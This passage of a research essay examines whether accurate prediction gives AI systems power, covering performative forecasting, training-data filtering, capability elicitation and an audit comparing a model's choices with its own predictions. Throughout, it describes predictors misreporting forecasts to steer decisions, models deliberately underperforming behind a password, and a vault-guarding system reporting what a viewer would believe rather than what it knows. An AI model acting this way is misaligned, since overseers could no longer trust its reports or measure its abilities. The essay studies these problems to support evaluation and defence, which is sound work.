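The 2026 design treats publishing a forecast as an action. The predictor estimates the consequences of each possible announcement, but those consequences never affect its training. If several forecasts are self-consistent, a separate program chooses between them using explicit rules that people can inspect. In the first bank example, the program could announce 40% because that is less harmful. The other forecast scores better on accuracy, so someone has to supply a preference for avoiding bank runs.

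Changing the scoring rule can help in simple cases. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) constructs rules for yes-or-no forecasts that remove the incentive to manipulate events. Oesterheld and colleagues show that if a forecast's influence is limited, a suitable rule can bring the best yes-or-no forecast as close as desired to a self-consistent one. They also prove that this is impossible in general for questions with more than two possible outcomes.

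Another approach is to ask for a separate forecast for each possible response. A regulator could ask how likely a bank run is if the government guarantees deposits and how likely it is if it doesn't. According to *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025), this avoids the problem if the forecast affects the outcome only through the response. A private report to the regulator may meet that condition, but a public forecast doesn't, because customers may react to it whatever the government does.

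Conditional forecasts also create a new incentive to misreport. In an example that Hudson takes from earlier work, a decision-maker wants a good result, which has a 50% chance under plan A and a 25% chance under plan B. If the predictor reports both chances accurately, the decision-maker chooses A, and the predictor's expected Brier score is 0.25 (lower is better). If it instead reports a 20% chance for A and the true chance for B, the decision-maker chooses B, and the predictor's expected score is 0.19. The false forecast for A is never tested because A is not carried out.

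Hudson proposes using two predictors and scoring each by how much it beats the other. A more predictable plan then benefits both equally, so neither gains by steering the decision. Suppose plan A has a 50% chance of success, and one predictor reports this accurately while the other deliberately understates it as 20%. The decision-maker uses the more favourable forecast for each plan and chooses A. The accurate predictor's average squared error is 0.25 and the other's is 0.34, so the dishonest predictor scores worse. This method worked in small experiments, and it reduced manipulation that the predictors had already learned. However, the main proof assumes that both predictors know the true probabilities. If they share a mistaken belief, competition gives neither an incentive to correct it.

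### Withholding dangerous knowledge

The necessity version suggests another safeguard. If a competent agent must have an accurate model of whatever its goals depend on, keeping it ignorant of a subject should limit what it can achieve there. Developers can attempt this by removing material on the subject from the training data.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested whether filtering training data could limit what language models learn about topics relevant to biological weapons. Filtering reduced this knowledge without harming the models' general performance. The reduction also withstood attempts to reverse it with up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (fragments of text). This matters most for models whose weights anyone can download, since users can often undo other safeguards by retraining the model.

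Results from other filtering experiments vary. In an experiment that Anthropic published in 2025, filtering cut a model's above-chance score on questions about weapons of mass destruction by only about a third. In 2026, Neil Rathi and Alec Radford used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They found that removing individual tokens from the training data did less damage to other abilities than removing whole documents, and that filtering worked better in larger models.

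Filtering training data is promising for removing specialised facts that few users need, but removing strategic awareness this way would be much harder. An AI system that helps to run a company has to know how people, organisations and computers work, and from the same knowledge it would learn how to gain influence. A system that reasons well can also infer some of what was filtered out. Even if its training data never mentioned AI systems resisting shutdown, it could work out that a computer can't finish a task while switched off.

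Filtering training data may also keep knowledge from an agent only temporarily. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* could still use dangerous information when it appeared in their prompts, so a model that can search the web may look up what it lacks. A guardrail also needs some of the knowledge that developers want to keep from agents, because a predictor with no knowledge of dangerous viruses can't recognise a plan to make one. Developers may therefore want to filter the agent's training data but not the guardrail's, and to restrict access to the guardrail.

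### Resources, trust and speed

Power also depends on things other than knowledge and prediction. In Turner and colleagues' definition, every agent acts perfectly, so all differences in power between agents come from their positions. A prisoner in chains has little power even if he predicts well. An investor who earns 17% on $1,000 makes $170, while a much worse one who earns 1% on $1 million makes $10,000.

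Carlsmith mentions similar doubts about the link between intelligence and power. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but don't control what happens to them, and a person with no education, tools or companions would probably do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. Much of human power comes from cooperation and from technology built up over generations. AI systems can draw on both, but mainly to the extent that people trust them with accounts, passwords and decisions.

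Speed could give AI systems an advantage even if they predict no better than people. Carlsmith notes that neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while computer chips run about two billion cycles a second. A cycle does much less than a neuron's signal, so this doesn't mean AI thinks ten million times faster. But a system that works many times faster than its opponents, or runs as thousands of copies, can try more plans and correct more mistakes before its opponents respond.

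Defenders of the prediction thesis can plausibly answer that good predictors will acquire these advantages, for example by trading profitably or foreseeing what will win people's trust. But acquiring them takes time and gives others a chance to notice. Until then, a mediocre predictor that controls a power grid may be more dangerous than a brilliant one that can only answer questions. Limits on an AI system's money, access and number of copies can therefore reduce the risk whichever version of the thesis is true, though the more useful the system is, the more reason people will have to relax them.

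## What it means for measuring what AI systems can do

Limits on what an AI system may do are only useful if the people who set them know roughly what it can do. Suppose a company will publish a model's weights only if the model completes fewer than half of a set of hacking tasks. In testing, the model completes 40%, so the company publishes the weights. A month later, someone gives the model better tools and it completes 60%. By then thousands of people have downloaded the weights, and the company can't recall them.

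Elicitation means getting an AI system to show its full ability through prompting, tools or further training. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists several methods. Testers can prompt a model to break a task into parts, give it internet access, pick the best of several answers or have copies of the model criticise each other. They can also build a scaffold, a program that runs the model repeatedly and manages its prompts and tools. Sometimes letting a model think is enough. In a ten-button version of Schmied and colleagues' bandit problem, Gemma 2 27B tried about a quarter of the buttons when it had to answer at once, and about 65% when it could reason in writing.

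*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) defines a model as having an ability if some reasonable prompt brings it out. Asking a model to translate like a professional counts as elicitation, but giving it a French–English dictionary does not, because the dictionary supplies the ability being tested. Under this definition, testers can show that a model has an ability, but they cannot easily show that it lacks one, because a better prompt may exist.

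### What each version of the thesis implies

If the variation version is true, forecasting scores would be a cheap early warning sign of strategic ability. Testing whether a model can run a company takes months, while forecasts are easy to collect and score. Metaculus' *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) reports that the makers of the best bots spent about $1.40 per question, so a thousand forecasts would cost about $1,400.

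How reliable the warning is depends on how strongly forecasting skill is linked to strategic ability. If forecasting skill accounts for a share s of the variation in strategic ability, and the link is roughly linear, then the spread in strategic ability among models with the same forecasting score is √(1 − s) times the original spread. Knowing a model's forecasting score therefore narrows the spread by only 29% when s is 50%, the minimum for the variation version to be true, and by 55% when s is 80%.

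Forecasting skill can be a useful sign of strategic ability even if it doesn't cause it, since better general reasoning may improve both. But it can become a less reliable sign when developers train a model specifically to forecast. Metaculus describes an open model, gpt-oss-120b, that matched Google's Gemini 3 Pro at forecasting after such training. Its higher score is little evidence that it became any better at running a company.

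If accurate prediction isn't sufficient for general agency, a model may make accurate predictions that it doesn't yet act on. When poor predictions limit a model, its ability should grow about as fast as its forecasts improve, and testers can watch that happen. But if the main weakness is something else, such as comparing options, a developer who fixes it could suddenly enable the model to use much of what it already knew. Testers couldn't anticipate this from the model's forecasting scores, because those wouldn't change.

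*We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad* argues that current models have a lot of untapped ability, and guesses that people have put at least ten times as much work into the scaffold for Claude Code, Anthropic's commercial programming tool, as into the one for Vending-Bench. If so, business tests may understate models' abilities more than programming tests do. Anthropic also thought many of the mistakes in its office shop came from poor scaffolding.

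The necessity version could help testers rule out a danger. If a model can't predict the results of actions in some field, even after serious elicitation, it shouldn't be able to pursue varied goals there. This inference has the best theoretical support of the three. However, a model's wrong answers don't prove that it can't make the predictions. For example, the Sokoban agent planned its routes internally but couldn't have answered a question about them.

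### How much elicitation adds

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) compares different enhancements by converting each into an equivalent amount of extra training. If an enhanced model trained with computation C performs as well as an ordinary model trained with C′, the gain is C′/C. For example, Toolformer, a small model trained to use a calculator and a search engine, beat GPT-3 on questions about facts, mathematics and dates. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computation to train, so the gain was at least 20.

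Most of the enhancements that Davidson and colleagues reviewed had a gain above 5, and the extra training typically cost less than 1% of the original training. But many gains applied to only one kind of task, and some enhancements made the model 100 times as expensive to run. They suggest a "safety buffer", which means starting protective measures before a model reaches a dangerous level. If the company in the hacking example expects elicitation to add 20 percentage points, it should lower its limit from 50% to 30%.

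Newer measurements suggest that the gains from scaffolding depend on how good the model already is. In 72 runs in *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), strong models built scaffolds that greatly improved weaker models' performance, but there was less to gain when the weaker model made fewer correctable errors. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found that these two commercial programming tools did no better than METR's default scaffolds with Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. That result compares working scaffolds with each other, so it doesn't show how the models would do without one.

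Forecasting tournaments come closer to that comparison, because Metaculus enters plain bots that have a simple prompt and a news search but no elaborate scaffold. In autumn 2025, the five best bots with scaffolds beat their plain counterparts by 5 to 11 points per question. On a yes-or-no question, 8 points is roughly the difference between giving the actual outcome a 60% and a 65% probability. New models were improving by about 0.9 points a month, so the scaffolds' advantage equaled between 6 and 12 months of progress, which is how Metaculus arrived at its estimate of nine months.

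Several people in the field told Astral Codex Ten that nine months was too low. The rankings in Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* don't clearly support them. The best plain bot came 2nd of 96 in the second quarter of 2025, 14th of 134 that autumn and 18th of 173 in spring 2026. The last two results are both just outside the top tenth, so the rankings don't show plain bots falling further behind after they lost ground in 2025.

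The estimate could also be too high. Metaculus measured the advantage of the five winners, whose results probably reflected luck as well as skill. *Helpful vs. Harmful Complexity for Forecasting*, by a tournament entrant, argues that scaffolding may not matter much because new models tend to absorb the improvements. Metaculus' *What AI forecasting strategy works best* checked 33 features of the spring 2026 bots and found that none was significantly linked to accuracy after correcting for the number of tests. But it covered only about 40 bots, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

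Metaculus concluded in 2025 that the choice of model mattered more than scaffolding. After the autumn tournament, Metaculus' *FutureEval forecasting bot maker survey* found that scaffolding made a much larger difference when everyone used the best models. These findings are compatible, because if all the bots use similar models, the choice of model can't explain much of the difference in their performance.

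Raising a model's reasoning effort can matter as much as adding a scaffold. Metaculus ran eight models at both standard and higher reasoning effort, and all eight scored better at the higher setting. GPT-5.1's average score rose from 4.6 to 11.3, a gain equal to about seven months of progress. A developer who used forecasting scores as an early warning would therefore have to test models with good scaffolds and at their highest reasoning effort, or the warning could come months late.

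### Recovering hidden skills

Further training can bring out abilities that prompting misses. To test this, Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password.

On tasks with long answers, such as programming, training on a single good example often recovered most of the hidden ability. Multiple-choice tasks required a few hundred examples, perhaps because each answer contains so little information. Training on one kind of problem also restored ability on others, including some locked behind a different password. When the examples came from a weaker model, the locked models surpassed that model but didn't recover fully.

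When no good examples were available, reinforcement learning often worked if the model's early attempts were good enough and the researchers could recognise a good answer. Both conditions are hard to meet for strategy. Nobody can demonstrate a strategy better than the best one known, and it may take years to tell whether a new one was good.

This experiment is also weaker evidence about unused predictions than it seems. With the password, the locked models could already do the whole task, so training only had to switch the skill on. A model that predicts well but chooses badly may never have learned to use its predictions when choosing, and one example might not be enough to teach it to do so.

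Training can also teach a new skill instead of uncovering one the model already has. A single example can't teach a model to program, but thousands might. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) offers a mathematical framework for distinguishing the two. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) proposes a practical test. Researchers train only a small, random share of a model's parameters, then divide its score by the score it reaches when they train all its parameters. They do the same with similar models that they believe lack the behaviour. If the model under test reaches 60% of its full score and the others reach only 20% of theirs, it probably had the behaviour already.

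### An audit of unused predictions

Evaluators can look for unused predictions by comparing a model's choices with the ones its own predictions recommend. The simulated shop described earlier would do this over a year of business. An audit of single decisions would be cheaper and could work as follows:

1. Write 100 decisions for a simulated setting, each with a stated goal and a fixed list of options.
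2. Give each decision to the model and record its choice.
3. In a new session, ask the model to predict the result of each option, without asking which is best or showing it the choice it made.
4. Have a simple program choose the option with the best predicted result.
5. Run every option in the simulation, then score the model's choices, the program's choices and the predictions.

If the model chooses correctly 55 times out of 100 and the program 75 times, the model loses 20 points in acting, because its own predictions would have supported 75 correct choices. It loses the other 25 in predicting, because the program goes wrong only when the predictions put the wrong option first. Okcu and colleagues similarly divide an agent's loss between its actions and its missing information, but in this test the evaluators state the goal and ask for the predictions, so they don't have to infer either.

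The 20 points are a net figure. The individual decisions might look like this:

| | Program right | Program wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model right | 50 | 5 | 55 |
| Model wrong | 25 | 20 | 45 |
| Total | 75 | 25 | 100 |

In 25 decisions, the model chose wrongly even though its predictions were good enough to identify the correct choice. In another five, it chose correctly although its predictions favored a different option, either by luck or because it used information missing from its reported predictions. These counts give the 20-point gap a margin of error of about 10 points either way.

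The prediction step also makes the model think about every option, and that alone might improve its choices. Evaluators can check this by having the model write its predictions and then choose in the same session. If it now gets 70 right, better prompting recovers 15 of the 20 points. The other five points come from decisions where the model still doesn't follow the predictions it has just written.

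For safety decisions, evaluators should assume this model can choose correctly at least 75 times, since almost anyone could write the program. A better scaffold might improve its predictions too. The audit supplies the options, so it doesn't test whether the model would have thought of them. A model that refuses to cheat a supplier would also lose points if the stated goal is profit, even though it has made no mistake by its own standards.

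Repeating the audit on many models would also test the variation version, because it scores predictions and choices in the same systems.

### Reading predictions from choices or internal activity

Besides asking a model what it predicts, we can infer its predictions from its choices. The extraction algorithm of Richens and colleagues recovers an agent's world model this way, but it can only recover predictions that affect those choices. It would leave out the predictions the agent doesn't use, which matter most here.

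The same choice can also result from different combinations of beliefs and goals. A model that orders little stock may predict low demand, or it may predict high demand but give more weight to avoiding debt.

A network's internal activity can reveal predictions that never show up in its actions, but a classifier trained on that activity may also pick up information the network doesn't use. Editing the activity usually redirected the Sokoban agent, but similar edits gave Okcu and colleagues little control over their model's move. Evaluators therefore have to intervene in each case to test whether the network uses the information. They also need correct answers to train a classifier, which they don't have for questions nobody can answer.

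A model's written reasoning is easier to read but can also mislead. Okcu and colleagues interrupted their model's reasoning and found that its preferred move had typically stopped changing by the halfway point. When the text also stated a choice, the preference almost always settled first, typically about 520 tokens earlier. Some of the reasoning may therefore justify a decision the model has already made, so the audit collects predictions in a new session.

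### Getting an honest report

The audit assumes that the model's reports match its predictions. In 2021, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described why this is hard to ensure, and called the problem eliciting latent knowledge. They imagined an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system predicts what a security camera will show after each possible action, and people use the predicted videos to choose an action. A thief could steal the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The system might have information that the diamond is gone, while its predicted video still shows a diamond.

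The obvious method is to train the system to answer "Is the diamond still there?" and reward it when people judge its answer correct. The system could then learn either to report what it knows or to say what a person watching the video would believe. Both strategies give the same answer, and so earn the same reward, unless people are fooled about what happened. Christiano and colleagues considered many training methods and found a possible way for each to fail.

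In the audit, the simulation records what really happened, so evaluators can check the answers. Using the same method in the real world can be dangerous. If a model predicts only next quarter's reported profit, a program that picks the action with the highest predicted profit may choose accounting fraud. The prediction would be accurate, but the owners would be worse off.

Evaluators can catch some false reports by asking a model the same question in several ways. For example, the probabilities it gives for sales above 100 and for sales of 100 or lower should add up to 100%. This check exposes inconsistent answers, but a model that gave consistent false answers would pass.

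### What scoring outcomes cannot settle

Some predictions take too long to score. Astral Codex Ten asked two AI forecasting systems whether the rate of common colds in America would halve by 2040. They put the probability at 7% and 8.8%, and a human superforecaster put it at 5% to 10%. Their agreement is mildly reassuring, but they may all have relied on the same evidence. Even in 2040, a single outcome won't show whether 7% or 8.8% was the better forecast.

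Testing models on past events saves time, but their training data may include the outcomes, and news searches can return articles written after the event. Telling models to answer as if the outcomes were unknown doesn't solve the problem. Metaculus cites a study that found a 52% gap in Brier scores when researchers tried this.

Scores also can't reveal what would have happened if someone had acted differently. Suppose a shop raises its prices only when demand is strong:

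| | Sales if it raises prices | Sales if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Strong demand | 110 | 120 |
| Weak demand | 70 | 80 |

A forecaster who doesn't know the level of demand predicts sales of 110 if the shop raises its prices and 80 if it doesn't. Both forecasts always come true, because the shop raises prices when demand is strong and keeps them down when it is weak. But a program that used these forecasts to maximise sales would always raise prices, and lose 10 sales each time by doing so. Exposing the error requires simulating both options or having real shops set their prices at random. Neither may be possible for one-off decisions, such as whether to merge with a rival.

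Finally, a model can score low because it lacks an ability or because it deliberately underperforms, and the score doesn't show which. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in cases where the model's overseers would be unlikely to find the answer themselves.
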